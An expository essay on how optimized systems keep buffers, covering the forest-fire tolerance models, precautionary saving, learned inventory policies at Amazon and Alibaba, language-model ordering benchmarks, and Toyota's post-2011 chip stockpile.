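The forest is a 32-by-32 grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, more likely in some cells than others, and the forester knows the probability for each cell. If the spark hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The forester wants to maximize the yield, which is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark.

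If the forester plants at random, extra trees raise the yield only up to a certain density. Above that density, most of the trees join into one cluster, a single spark can destroy nearly everything, and the yield falls towards zero. A forester who chooses each location can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle's program started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always where it raised the expected yield most. It tried only a small fraction of the possible layouts, but still reached a yield above 0.9. The trees stood in compact patches separated by lines of empty cells.

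Those empty lines are firebreaks, and they count as buffers here because the forester could have planted them. Optimization kept buffers but concentrated them where sparks were likely, leaving large unbroken patches where sparks were rare. Carlson and Doyle call this kind of design "highly optimized tolerance". It handles the shocks its designer planned for very well, but is extremely sensitive to unexpected shocks and to flaws in the design.

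As with the newsagent, a forester with a better forecast keeps fewer buffers, which here are firebreaks. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best forest has patches of equal size separated by firebreaks. If the forester knows exactly where the spark will land, the best plan is to leave that one cell empty and plant all the others.

### How large each patch should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the best patch sizes. They treat the forest as a continuous region with total area 1. Let s be the area of the patch around a given point, and p the probability of a spark per unit of area there.

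Firebreaks use up land in proportion to their length. The boundary of a patch grows with the square root of its area, so the firebreaks around it use 2ag√s of land, where a is the cost per unit of length and g is a number close to 1 that depends on the patch's shape. (For square patches g is exactly 1, because each patch has four sides and shares each of them with a neighbor.) Dividing by the patch's area gives 2ag/√s of firebreak for each unit of forest. The average yield is therefore

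Y = 1 − ∫ p × s − ∫ 2ag/√s

where ∫ means adding up over the whole forest. The first integral is the average area that burns, and the second is the land the forester gives up to firebreaks.

The forester can choose the patch size separately for each part of the forest. Making the patches in one part slightly larger raises the expected fire loss there at a rate of p, and saves firebreak land at a rate of ag/s^(3/2). The best size is the one at which these are equal:

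p = ag/s^(3/2), or s = (ag/p)^(2/3).

Patches should therefore be 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. Substituting the rule into the yield formula shows that even a forester who cares only about average yield gives up exactly twice as much land to firebreaks as fire destroys on average.

Suppose a forest has a dry half and a wet half, and 1,000 of every 1,001 sparks land in the dry half. If the best patch size in the dry half is 0.1% of the forest, the best size in the wet half is 10%, so the dry half has 500 patches and the wet half has five. Firebreaks take up 0.22% of the land, and the average fire burns 0.11% of the forest.

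### The large fires that a perfect model accepts

In this example, one fire in 1,001 starts in the wet half and burns a tenth of the whole forest, about 90 times as much as the average fire. The forester knows this but doesn't add firebreaks, because halving the size of the wet patches would save 0.005% of the forest on average, while the extra firebreaks would take up 0.008%. The newsvendor in the earlier example ignored a known emergency for the same reason.

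When spark density varies smoothly across the forest, the sizes of the fires follow a power law, which means that the chance of a fire of at least a given size is proportional to that size raised to a fixed power. Newman and colleagues derive this for sparks that are most common at one point and thin out around it like a two-dimensional bell curve. On such a curve, the chance that a spark lands somewhere with a density below p is proportional to p. By the patch rule, the places with lower spark density are those with larger patches, and p is proportional to 1/s^(3/2). It follows that

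chance of a fire of size s or more = constant × s^(−3/2).

A fire four times as large is only one-eighth as likely. The distribution of fire sizes has a fat tail, meaning very large fires are much more likely than under a bell curve. The sparks follow a bell curve, so the fat tail comes from the forester's decision to leave large patches where sparks are rare. Newman and colleagues confirmed the formula by simulating a forest of 128 by 128 cells.

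Real wildfires have an even fatter tail: a fire four times as large is only about half as likely. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (Manning, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) attributes the difference to the supply of firebreaks. The formula above assumes that firebreaks are plentiful, so that patch size changes gradually from place to place. A version with scarce firebreaks predicts the fatter tail and fits data on wildfires and power outages well. But a good fit is weak evidence that anyone optimized a real forest or power grid, since other processes also produce power laws. Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

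### A forester who fears ruin

Newman and colleagues argue that maximizing average yield is a mistake even when the forester's model is perfect. They compare it to gambling with a 60% chance of doubling any stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, about six times the original stake after ten bets, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then.

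To model risk aversion, economists use a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and assume that people maximize the average of that value. Newman and colleagues give their forester the function

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

where s is the share of the forest that burns. When α is 1, this is just the share left standing (1 − s), and the forester is risk-neutral. When α is below 1, each further acre lost matters more than the one before. At α = −3, for example, an acre matters 16 times as much when half the forest has gone as when all of it is standing. Whenever α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

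The forester now maximizes average utility with a fixed amount of firebreak, and the patch rule becomes

p × s^(3/2) × (1 − s)^(α − 1) = λ

where λ is a constant that depends on how much firebreak there is. When α is 1, the new factor disappears and the old rule returns. The factor is also close to 1 for small patches, so their sizes hardly change. But at α = −3 it equals 16 for a patch that covers half the forest. The forester protects that patch as if sparks there were 16 times as likely as they are.

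Small fires still follow the power law, but very large ones become much rarer. With a negative α, the probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. At α = −5, the power law holds only for about the smallest fifth of the range of fire sizes.

This protection sacrificed little timber in the simulations. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells, with sparks following a bell-curve distribution, the mean yield was 0.904 for the risk-neutral forester, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. The most cautious forester gave up less than 2% of the timber to rule out losing everything. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models, or in a forest where firebreaks use up more land.

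The result makes the original forest weaker evidence against optimization itself. The risk-neutral and risk-averse foresters both optimize with the same perfect information, but they accept different disasters because they have different objectives. For the same reason, the result gives little support to the claim that better information would have prevented the disasters.

### When the sparks fall somewhere else

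The forest has a separate weakness if the forester's model is wrong. Carlson and Doyle considered a forest designed for sparks that follow a bell curve but hit by sparks that are equally likely everywhere. The probability of a fire then rises in proportion to its size, so large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also be a serious flaw, because it lets fire pass into the next patch. A forest planted at random has neither weakness, because its fires don't depend on where sparks tend to fall and one more tree usually makes little difference, but it has a much lower yield.

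In the forest with a dry half and a wet half, the average fire burns 0.11% of the trees if the map of spark risks is right. If sparks fall evenly, half of them land in the huge wet patches and the average fire burns 5.05%, 46 times as much. A forester who had known this would have made every patch 0.16% of the forest, so the average fire would have burned 0.16%.

Newman and colleagues conjecture that risk aversion would help here too. A risk-averse forester's largest patches are smaller, so a fire that starts in an unexpected place or leaks through a gap should do less damage. The conjecture is plausible, but they didn't test it, and risk aversion helps only slightly in the example with two halves. At α = −3 the forester shrinks the wet patches from 10% of the forest to 8%, because losing a tenth of the forest is still far from ruin.

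A risk-neutral forester who doubts the map would build many more firebreaks. Suppose the forester thinks there is a 1% chance that the map is useless and sparks fall evenly. The forester should then use the patch rule with the average of the map's spark density and the even density, weighted by their probabilities. In the wet half, this average is six times the density on the map, and the best patch shrinks to 3% of the forest. The table compares four foresters with the same firebreak costs.

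| Forester | Size of a wet patch | Land in firebreaks | Average fire if the map is right | Average fire if sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the map, risk-neutral | 10% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Trusts the map, risk-averse (α = −3) | 8% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 4.05% |
| Gives a 1% chance that the map is wrong, risk-neutral | 3% | 0.24% | 0.10% | 1.57% |
| Gives a 10% chance that the map is wrong, risk-neutral | 0.7% | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.42% |

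This example is the strongest support for the reply to the critics. A forester with 10% doubt about the map and no aversion to risk gives up an extra 0.05% of the land to firebreaks, which cuts the damage from a wrong map by more than 90%. But this depends on what the forester doubts. One who worried only that the dry half might be even drier than the map showed would add no firebreaks in the wet half.

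Designers can also plan for flaws they can't locate. Carlson and Doyle note that a forester can protect against gaps in firebreaks, or against several sparks at once, by accepting a lower yield. They describe backing off from the best possible yield as a common engineering strategy. For an optimizer whose model included these risks, much the same design might give the best yield.

### A forest with many owners

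Few large systems have a single designer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divided a forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots, each with a different owner. The number of owners ranged from one to 16,384 (one per cell). Each owner maximized the expected number of surviving trees on their own plot, minus any cost of planting. Lightning was most likely in the top left corner. The researchers had each owner repeatedly revise their plot in response to what the others had planted, to approximate a state in which no owner could gain by changing their own plot alone.

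When each cell has its own owner and planting is free, self-interested owners leave no firebreaks. Each owner does best by planting and ignores the danger the tree creates for the neighbors. The whole grid becomes a single patch, and any lightning strike burns all of it.

Up to about 1,000 owners, though, the amount of land in firebreaks in the simulations rose as the number of owners increased. A single forester put most of the firebreaks near the top left corner and relied on them to protect everything else. An owner far from that corner couldn't rely on the neighbors to stop a fire, so it was worth giving up a little land to keep their fires out. Neighbors also ended up building firebreaks that ran across several plots and protected them all. When planting was free, the total yield stayed fairly close to the single forester's best until there were about 256 owners. It then collapsed, to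 almost zero with 4,096 owners. With that many owners, each plot had only four cells, too few for a firebreak to be worthwhile except where lightning was very likely.

The owners also put their firebreaks in different places. Even with 16 owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the grid and had little to do with where lightning usually struck. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the lightning's center to random points on the grid, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners lost much less of their yield than the single forester's did.

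The owners built firebreaks to stop fires spreading from their neighbors' plots. The firebreaks also helped when the map was wrong about lightning, though no owner had planned for that. A company that bought up 64 plots would remove most of the firebreaks as waste if it trusted the map. It would gain a little timber and make the forest more fragile, much as the critics say. If it doubted the map, it would keep some of them.

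Dividing up the forest made it safer in some ways, but the 90th-percentile fire size (the size only one fire in ten exceeded) grew steadily with the number of owners, even when lightning struck where everyone expected.

### Why risk aversion alone doesn't lead to saving

Since risk aversion led Newman and colleagues' forester to make the largest patches smaller, one might expect any risk-averse optimizer to hold larger buffers. Economists who study household saving have found that this doesn't follow. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, was the first to work out what else is needed, according to Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*

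Suppose a household has an income of 100 this year. Next year it will have 150 or 50 with equal probability, an average of 100. Savings earn no interest, and the household cares about both years equally. If next year's income were certain to be 100, it would have no reason to save, so anything it saves is precautionary.

The household should save until one more dollar spent now is worth as much as one more dollar spent next year is worth on average. The value of one more dollar is called marginal utility. A household is risk-averse if its marginal utility falls as it spends more, but the amount it saves depends on how marginal utility falls.

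Suppose first that the household's utility is the logarithm of its spending. Marginal utility is then 1 divided by spending. If it saves nothing, an extra dollar is worth 1/100, or 0.0100, this year. Next year it will be worth 1/150 or 1/50, which averages 0.0133. A dollar is worth a third more next year, so the household should save. If it saves an amount x, the two values are equal when

1/(100 − x) = ½ × 1/(150 + x) + ½ × 1/(50 + x).

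This simplifies to x² + 100x − 1,250 = 0, and x is about 11.2. The household spends about 89 this year, and either 161 or 61 next year.

Now suppose the household's utility from spending c is c − c²/400. Its marginal utility, 1 − c/200, falls in a straight line. If the household saves nothing, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 this year. Next year it will be worth 0.25 if income is high and 0.75 if income is low, which also averages 0.5. The household therefore saves nothing, however uncertain its income is within the range where the formula makes sense. It is still risk-averse, because it would give up almost 12 of next year's average income of 100 in exchange for a guaranteed amount.

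The households behave differently because of the precautionary motive: the logarithm's marginal utility rises faster and faster as spending falls, so a bad year raises it by more than a good year lowers it. In 1990 Miles Kimball named the underlying property "prudence" and measured it by how strongly marginal utility curves, just as economists measure risk aversion by how strongly utility curves.

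A risk-neutral household values every dollar equally, so it doesn't care whether it spends a dollar this year or next. If saving costs anything, such as a bank fee, the household saves nothing. The risk-neutral shop kept stock because shortages were expensive, and the risk-neutral investor waited to use later news, but saving a dollar gives this household neither advantage.

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) helps explain why risk aversion was enough for the forester but not for the household. Saving raises next year's spending by the same amount in good years and bad, so it increases the average without reducing the spread. A smaller patch reduces the loss only if a fire starts there, so it works more like insurance. Risk aversion is enough to justify protection that pays out only when things go wrong, but justifying a general reserve, which is available whatever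 happens, also requires prudence.

Ventura and Horioka describe two situations in which a risk-averse household saves without being prudent. In one, income can fall but can't rise, as with the risk of losing a job. Their example is a household with straight-line marginal utility that earns 20 now and has a 50% chance of losing its whole income next year. It saves 5, but it would also save 5 if it knew that next year's income would be 10, so it is responding to the lower average and not to the uncertainty. In the other situation, the household insures itself rather than building a general reserve. It sells a claim on the extra income it would receive in a good year and puts the proceeds into a safe asset, which evens out next year's income without reducing what it spends today.

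The reserve itself may also be at risk. Sandmo quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that people in earlier times saved little because someone stronger might take what they put aside. A greater risk of losing savings gives a household a reason to save more, in case little is left, and also a reason to save less, since each dollar saved is less secure. Which reason is stronger depends on the household's preferences. If all of next year's spending has to come from savings, the two cancel out exactly for a household with logarithmic utility. Physical buffers can have the same problem, as when a cold spell shuts down a power grid's reserve plants along with the ordinary ones.

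Real households appear to have a precautionary motive for saving, but probably a modest one. Castaldo and Tirelli (2025), in *Subjective income risk and precautionary saving*, used a 2012 Bank of Italy survey that asked people how likely they thought various changes in their income were over the next year. It also asked about their patience, attitude to risk and access to credit, which most surveys leave out. Among 1,264 households with respondents under 65, those that saw more risk in their income held more wealth relative to their long-run income, after allowing for these factors. Castaldo and Tirelli estimate that precautionary saving made up 4% to 6% of net wealth on average, or roughly €12,000 to €18,000 for a household with the sample's average wealth of about €296,000.

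Some earlier estimates were much higher. Ventura and Horioka cite an American study that attributed between 32% and 50% of its sample's wealth to differences in uncertainty. *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners* gives one reason such figures may be too high. Business owners have unusually volatile incomes and also hold a lot of wealth for other reasons, so including them makes risk appear to cause more saving than it does. When that paper analyzed American business owners and other households separately, precautionary saving against labor income risk came to less than 10% of wealth in both groups.

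## What fuller models did to stock levels at Amazon and Alibaba

The examples so far, of shops, foresters and households, are theoretical. Amazon and Alibaba have let learning algorithms decide how much stock to buy for real warehouses, and researchers at both companies have published the results. If the reply to the critics is right, an algorithm whose model includes more of what can go wrong should usually hold more stock, at least where running out costs more than having stock left over. The Amazon trials give some support to this prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. Alibaba, which used a simpler model, reduced its stock.

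### How an algorithm learns what to order

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to decide how many units of a product to buy each week. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts itself towards actions that bring more reward. The network's inputs are the stock on hand, the orders on their way, past demand, the price and cost, and the time until the next public holiday.

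A retailer can't let an untrained program place real orders, so the network is trained on past data. Madeka and colleagues assume that the retailer's orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times. Under this assumption, if customers wanted 40 kettles one week in 2018, they would have wanted 40 whether the warehouse held 10 or 100. The simulator can therefore replay that week with a different order and calculate what would have sold. Sales records omit customers who found nothing in stock, so the researchers estimate the missing demand from the number of people who viewed the product's web page and the usual share of viewers who buy.

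The network's reward for each week is

reward = price × units sold − purchase cost × units ordered

and the simulator adds up the weeks, discounting later ones slightly. It can also calculate how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would change the total. The training program nudges all of those numbers in the direction that raises the total, replays the data and repeats.

This objective is risk-neutral. It is also narrow, because it counts a shortage only as missed sales and ignores customers who never come back.

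It can still justify a great deal of stock. One of the older ordering rules that Madeka and colleagues used for comparison is a version of the newsvendor rule in which a leftover unit costs only the interest on its purchase price, since the retailer can sell it later. If a product costs $15 and sells for $20, and interest is 0.2% a week, a missed sale costs $5 and a leftover costs 3 cents. The critical ratio is then 0.994. (This ignores storage fees and the risk that nobody will ever want the product.)

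*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) later tested the training method on textbook inventory problems, including perishable goods and products with two suppliers, and found that it matched or beat the established rules. The amount of stock a trained network holds therefore probably depends more on its simulator and reward than on any failure to optimize. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what the method has achieved.

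### Suppliers who send less than the order

In the first simulator, every order arrived complete after a random delay. Real suppliers often send only part of an order, or send it in several shipments. Madeka and colleagues warned in a footnote that a policy of always buying more might do better in reality than in their simulator, because the extra stock would cover the weeks when suppliers fell short.

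The newsvendor shop shows how large this effect can be. Suppose again that demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the critical ratio is 0.95. The supplier sends either the whole order or half of it, with equal probability, and the shop pays only for what arrives. The table compares three shops that order from this supplier but have different beliefs about it.

| What the shop believes | Order | Average delivery | Share of days it runs out |
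|---|---|---|---|
| Every order arrives in full | 133 | 100 | 50% |
| Three quarters of every order arrives | 177 | 133 | 36% |
| All or half arrives, with equal probability | 241 | 181 | 8% |

The second shop orders more than the first only to correct for the average shortfall. Both shops expect to receive 133 units, so the second doesn't intend to hold a larger buffer. The third shop does hold a larger buffer, because it knows that deliveries are unpredictable. If a shortage cost only as much as a leftover, knowing this would lead it to hold less, with an average delivery of 85 units instead of 100.

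In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2024), Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues built a simulator with this kind of supplier. Their delivery model predicts the size and timing of one shipment after another, as a language model predicts words. In their example, an order for 10 units arrives as shipments of 3, 5 and 4. The total can exceed the order because the retailer's software may round orders up to a supplier's minimum or to whole cases. The researchers fitted the model to purchase orders placed for 250,000 products between May 2017 and February 2019.

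They then replayed the following year in the new simulator. With the total reward from a newsvendor-style rule set to 100, a network trained on whole deliveries earned 110 and one trained on partial and split deliveries earned 118. The second network placed larger orders, and the difference was greatest for products whose suppliers tended to send less than the retailer ordered.

This is the cleanest comparison of the two models, since both networks faced the same products in the same year. But Andaz and colleagues acknowledge that the second network was bound to have an advantage in the simulator it was trained in. Larger orders are also weak evidence of a larger buffer, because part of the increase may only correct for an average shortfall like the second shop's.

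### Three trials in Amazon's warehouses

The researchers also ran three trials in real warehouses, all before January 2024. In each, the trained network set the orders for some products and the company's existing system set them for others. The existing system used a base-stock policy, which sets a target stock level for each product and orders enough to reach it. The first trial covered 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The second and third each covered thousands of products in the retailer's US store for several months.

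| Change compared with the existing system | Trial 1: whole orders after a random delay | Trial 2: partial and split deliveries | Trial 3: partial and split deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Reward | No significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Sales | No significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Order quantity | +31.1% | −7.2% | No significant change |

The second trial is the best real-world evidence here for the reply. In it, a risk-neutral algorithm that modeled supply problems more fully held 11.1% more stock than the existing system and earned 3.5% more.

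The first trial is harder to interpret. Madeka and colleagues had earlier estimated that the algorithm with the thinner model reduced inventory by about 12%, plus or minus 6 percentage points, and found no significant change in revenue. When Andaz and colleagues reran that trial in their fuller simulator, the result was consistent with the actual fall in inventory.

The fuller model may not account for the whole difference between a 15.2% cut and an 11.1% increase. No trial compared the two networks directly, and the products, the season and the performance of the existing system may all have differed between the separate trials.

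The fuller model also changed several things at once, including how it treated partial deliveries, split deliveries and rounding. Rounding up adds units to the warehouse even when no buffer is intended. A network trained to account for this can order less, which may be why order quantities fell in the second trial while inventory rose. In the first trial, by contrast, the network ordered 31.1% more and ended up with less stock. It may have kept reordering units that suppliers had failed to send, but Andaz and colleagues don't explain the figure.

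In the third trial, the researchers chose a policy that they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system. The 3.3% increase in stock therefore reflects their choice as well as the model. The reward still rose by 2.7%, so some of the benefit probably came from holding the right products at the right time. The airline researchers similarly recommend putting spare minutes where they help most.

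The delivery model, which forecast when orders would be complete, also became less accurate at estimating risk. Outcomes it gave a 10% to 20% chance happened 14% of the time in the year after the training data ended, but typically 25% to 30% of the time during the third trial. The network still earned more than the existing system, even though it relied on out-of-date estimates of how uncertain deliveries were.

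The model included only routine supply problems. The researchers fitted and checked it on orders that ended on February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted supply chains around the world. A model can learn from such data that a supplier often sends 75 units instead of 100, but not how often every supplier in a region stops at once.

### Alibaba's simpler model

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning algorithm that by October 2025 was managing all the stock that Alibaba itself owns and sells on Tmall, its online shopping platform. This stock included over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. A neural network sets a target for total stock, and the system orders the difference between that target and what the company already has or has ordered.

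In the simulator used to train this network, every order arrives in full after a fixed number of days, typically five or seven. Alibaba had used learning algorithms for some products since 2020, and an earlier published version mainly addressed the problem of suppliers sending less than the full order during the pandemic. The new version uses a single model for all products instead of separate models for different product groups.

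Xie and colleagues warn that a policy trained on fixed delivery times may fail to keep enough stock if actual times are highly random. They still defend the simplification because, in their experience, a simpler model improves training enough to outweigh the loss of realism. This is a serious practical objection to the idea that a fuller model always leads to better decisions, since an algorithm also has to be able to learn from the model.

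The network is trained to reduce two measures rather than to maximize profit. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with no stock left, and the turnover time is the average stock divided by average daily sales. The researchers write that the cost of a shortage is hard to measure, partly because the company can't observe how much customers would have bought. In one set of tests, the training objective treated a one-percentage-point fall in the stockout rate as worth about the same as a two-day fall in turnover time.

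This objective penalizes long shortages but ignores how many customers they affect, so a day when one customer goes without counts the same as a day when a thousand do. It would therefore put too little weight on preparing the network for a sudden surge in demand, even if the surge were forecast perfectly.

Alibaba first tried the new algorithm in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products, chosen because their stock was badly managed. Compared with other imports, their turnover time fell by 9.5 days and their stockout rate fell by 0.83%. In April 2025, the company extended the algorithm to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Too few products remained on the old systems for a direct comparison, so the researchers used actual delivery times to simulate what those systems would have done that month. Stock under the new algorithm was lower by about one day for imported products and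 two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in the stockout rate.

The old systems were a mixture of earlier learning algorithms and conventional forecasting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assuming fixed delivery times. Better demand forecasts could have produced the same cut.

Alibaba estimates that the change removed 350 million yuan of stock from a total of 5 billion and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. If a serious disruption comes once every ten years, the cut loses money on average when having less stock adds more than 133 million yuan to the losses from each disruption. If one comes once a century, the threshold is 1.33 billion yuan, nearly four times the value of the stock removed. A company that knew these risks exactly might still make the cut, but the training objective doesn't weigh the savings against these losses.

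### Why ordinary months say little about disruptions

The unchanged stockout rate shows that Alibaba could handle everyday variation with less stock, but the extra stock could have been either waste or an emergency reserve.

Suppose one warehouse keeps at least ten days' worth of sales in stock and another keeps at least three. In ordinary months neither runs out, and the second looks better managed. If deliveries stop for two weeks when both are at these minimums, the first is empty for four days and the second for eleven.

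Short trials will usually miss a rare disruption. If one comes every ten years on average, a 26-week trial has about a 95% chance of including none. Alibaba's comparison covered a single month. The researchers also compared July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found that turnover time for imported products had fallen by 20%. However, they chose those months because they were calm, with no major sales events.

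Testing more products doesn't solve this problem. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the replayed data will estimate the average reward per product of every candidate policy with an error of at most

T × R × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

Here T is the number of weeks, R is the gap between the largest and smallest possible weekly rewards, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of products and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 times as many products, the maximum error is ten times smaller. But the proof assumes that the products' histories are independent. A port closure is a common-cause failure, a single event that disrupts many products at once. The histories of ten thousand products that pass through the same port may therefore all record the same single closure, or no closure if the port stayed open.

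Retraining can erase what a network learned from earlier disruptions. Alibaba aims to retrain its network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. A brief disruption that comes once in ten years would appear in only about one in 40 of these 90-day periods. In the other periods, the network would have no data from which to learn to prepare for one. Just after a disruption, the data would greatly overstate how often such events happen, and the network might buy too much.

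### Language models as inventory managers

Researchers have also had orders placed by general-purpose language models, which learn from text and have no special training in managing a warehouse. Newer models have since surpassed all of those tested below.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the newsvendor problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. Each model ordered a product for 15 rounds and was told the demand and its profit after each one. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten sequences of demand. The product sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, and leftovers were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The table gives the models' average orders and those of people in an experiment published in 2000.

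| Cost of the product | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 francs | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| 9 francs | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |

The models ordered too little when shortages were expensive and too much when leftover stock was expensive. GPT-4 had the costs and the full distribution of demand, but its order barely changed when the product became three times as expensive. The biases persisted even when Liu and colleagues supplied the formula for the best order, so a correct world model was not enough to produce the right buffer.

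Language models differ a great deal in how much stock they hold. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in several simulated supply chains. In one task, a single warehouse faced random demand and delivery times over many periods. The stock column below gives average inventory as a multiple of average demand per period.

| Model | Stock | Share of periods out of stock | Average cost |
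|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o overestimated the uncertainty in demand and ordered too much. DeepSeek-V3 held little stock and ran out more than half the time. GPT-4.1 ran out about as often as Qwen-2.5 while holding roughly a third as much stock, so Qwen-2.5's extra stock was poorly timed and gave it hardly any protection. Deliveries in this task could be late but always arrived.

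Only one of the three language-model tests included anything like a supply disruption. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), Baek, Fu and colleagues built 1,320 simulated inventory problems, some with invented demand and some based on sales at the clothing retailer H&M. In a third of the problems, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, and their main results are for Gemini. They scored each method by its profit as a share of the profit it would have made by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

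When orders could disappear, a standard ordering rule scored 0.15, Gemini alone scored 0.35, and Gemini given the rule's recommendation scored 0.39. The rule sets a target and subtracts the stock already on its way. It still counts lost orders as on their way, so it orders too little. Gemini could detect that a shipment was overdue and replace it. When Gemini was given the rule's recommendation, its instructions also included a warning that the rule couldn't detect lost orders.

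Gemini was poor at adjusting its buffers to their value. Across all the problems, Baek and colleagues measured how often each method had stock left at the end of a period. Gemini working alone had stock left 74% of the time when the critical ratio was 0.50, and only 76% of the time when it was 0.95. This suggests that it held too much when shortages were cheap and too little when they were expensive, although delivery delays meant that no method could match the ratio exactly. The standard rule's figure rose more, from 47% to 60%, but it also fell far short at the higher ratio.

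The lost orders were also a mild kind of disruption. Each order had a one in four chance of being lost, independently of the others, so a manager would see a loss within a few periods and could learn to expect more. A manager couldn't learn in this way to expect a rare event that stopped every delivery at once after years without trouble.

In a classroom experiment, 69 people played three of the H&M problems. They scored 0.53 on average when they saw both the rule's recommendation and the language model's reasoning before deciding for themselves. The language model scored 0.48 when it made the final decision from the rule's recommendation, and people who saw only the rule's recommendation scored 0.47. Baek and colleagues found that people improved decisions by intervening when the model had reasoned badly, for example when it had missed a lost order.

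## Toyota's chip stockpile from 2011 to 2026

Neither Amazon's trials nor Alibaba's included a shock that stopped many suppliers at once. Toyota suffered one on March 11, 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan, and it responded by building a buffer of chips. Toyota had pioneered just-in-time production, in which parts reach the assembly line in small quantities only when workers need them, and carmakers around the world copied the method. Its chip stockpile is the strongest real case for the reply to the critics because a company best known for avoiding buffers learned more about its risks and chose to pay for one.

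### What Toyota found out in 2011

The earthquake did limited damage to Toyota's own factories, but the company stopped building cars throughout Japan because it ran short of parts and materials. According to 虎嗅网's *地震再次逼停丰田* (2026), a Chinese history of how Japan's carmakers have coped with earthquakes, Toyota sent teams to about 200 supplier sites and then traced those suppliers' own suppliers. It found 659 damaged sites and 1,260 affected parts and materials. Shirouzu reported in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Reuters, March 2021) that output took four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere.

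Toyota lost some of that time because it didn't know who its indirect suppliers were. *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021) describes managers in a war room phoning around for names and addresses and sticking notes to the walls. Toyota later built a database called RESCUE (Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency), which maps its suppliers and their suppliers and covers about 6,800 items. Toyota's head of procurement said in 2020 that RESCUE had cut the time to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

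A better supply-chain map doesn't add any stock, and a company that finds problems sooner may even need slightly less. But the map can show that apparently separate suppliers share a weakness. After the earthquake, Honda discovered that many of its direct suppliers bought from the same damaged materials plant.

### How the stockpile works

One of the worst losses was Renesas's plant in Naka, which made chips for cars. Renesas at first expected repairs to take six months, but got part of the plant running again after three. Toyota listed 500 priority items that needed a secure supply, including Renesas chips. Its new business continuity plan required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on the time from order to delivery.

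Suppose Toyota uses 10,000 chips of a certain type each month, and a new order takes four months to arrive. If the plant that makes them burns down and Toyota immediately orders from another, a stock of 40,000 chips will last until the first delivery. A chip that takes two months to arrive needs only half as much stock.

To set the size of this buffer, Toyota needs to know how long a replacement takes, but not how likely an earthquake, fire or trade dispute is. The stock can therefore protect against causes that nobody thought of, which weakens the claim that an optimizer must foresee a particular event to be ready for it. But it only works if the interruption is no longer than Toyota planned for and another supplier can deliver on the usual schedule.

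Toyota still had to decide that the stock was worth its cost, and it hasn't published a calculation. Suppose a chip costs $10, storage and interest come to $1 a year, and without the chip Toyota can't finish a car that would earn $2,000. Under the newsvendor model, Toyota should hold the chip if the chance of needing it in a given year is more than 1 in 2,000. With similar figures, even a risk-neutral carmaker in Japan would hold the stock. The case is weaker if a disaster cuts off many different parts at once, because finishing a car then requires a stored unit of every missing part.

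Toyota demands price cuts from its suppliers every year and pays for the arrangement indirectly, by returning part of the savings to those that hold chips for it. According to Shirouzu, the holders are parts makers such as Denso, which the Toyota group partly owns, chip makers such as Renesas and Taiwan's TSMC, and chip traders. An inspection of only Toyota's own warehouses would have missed most of this stock.

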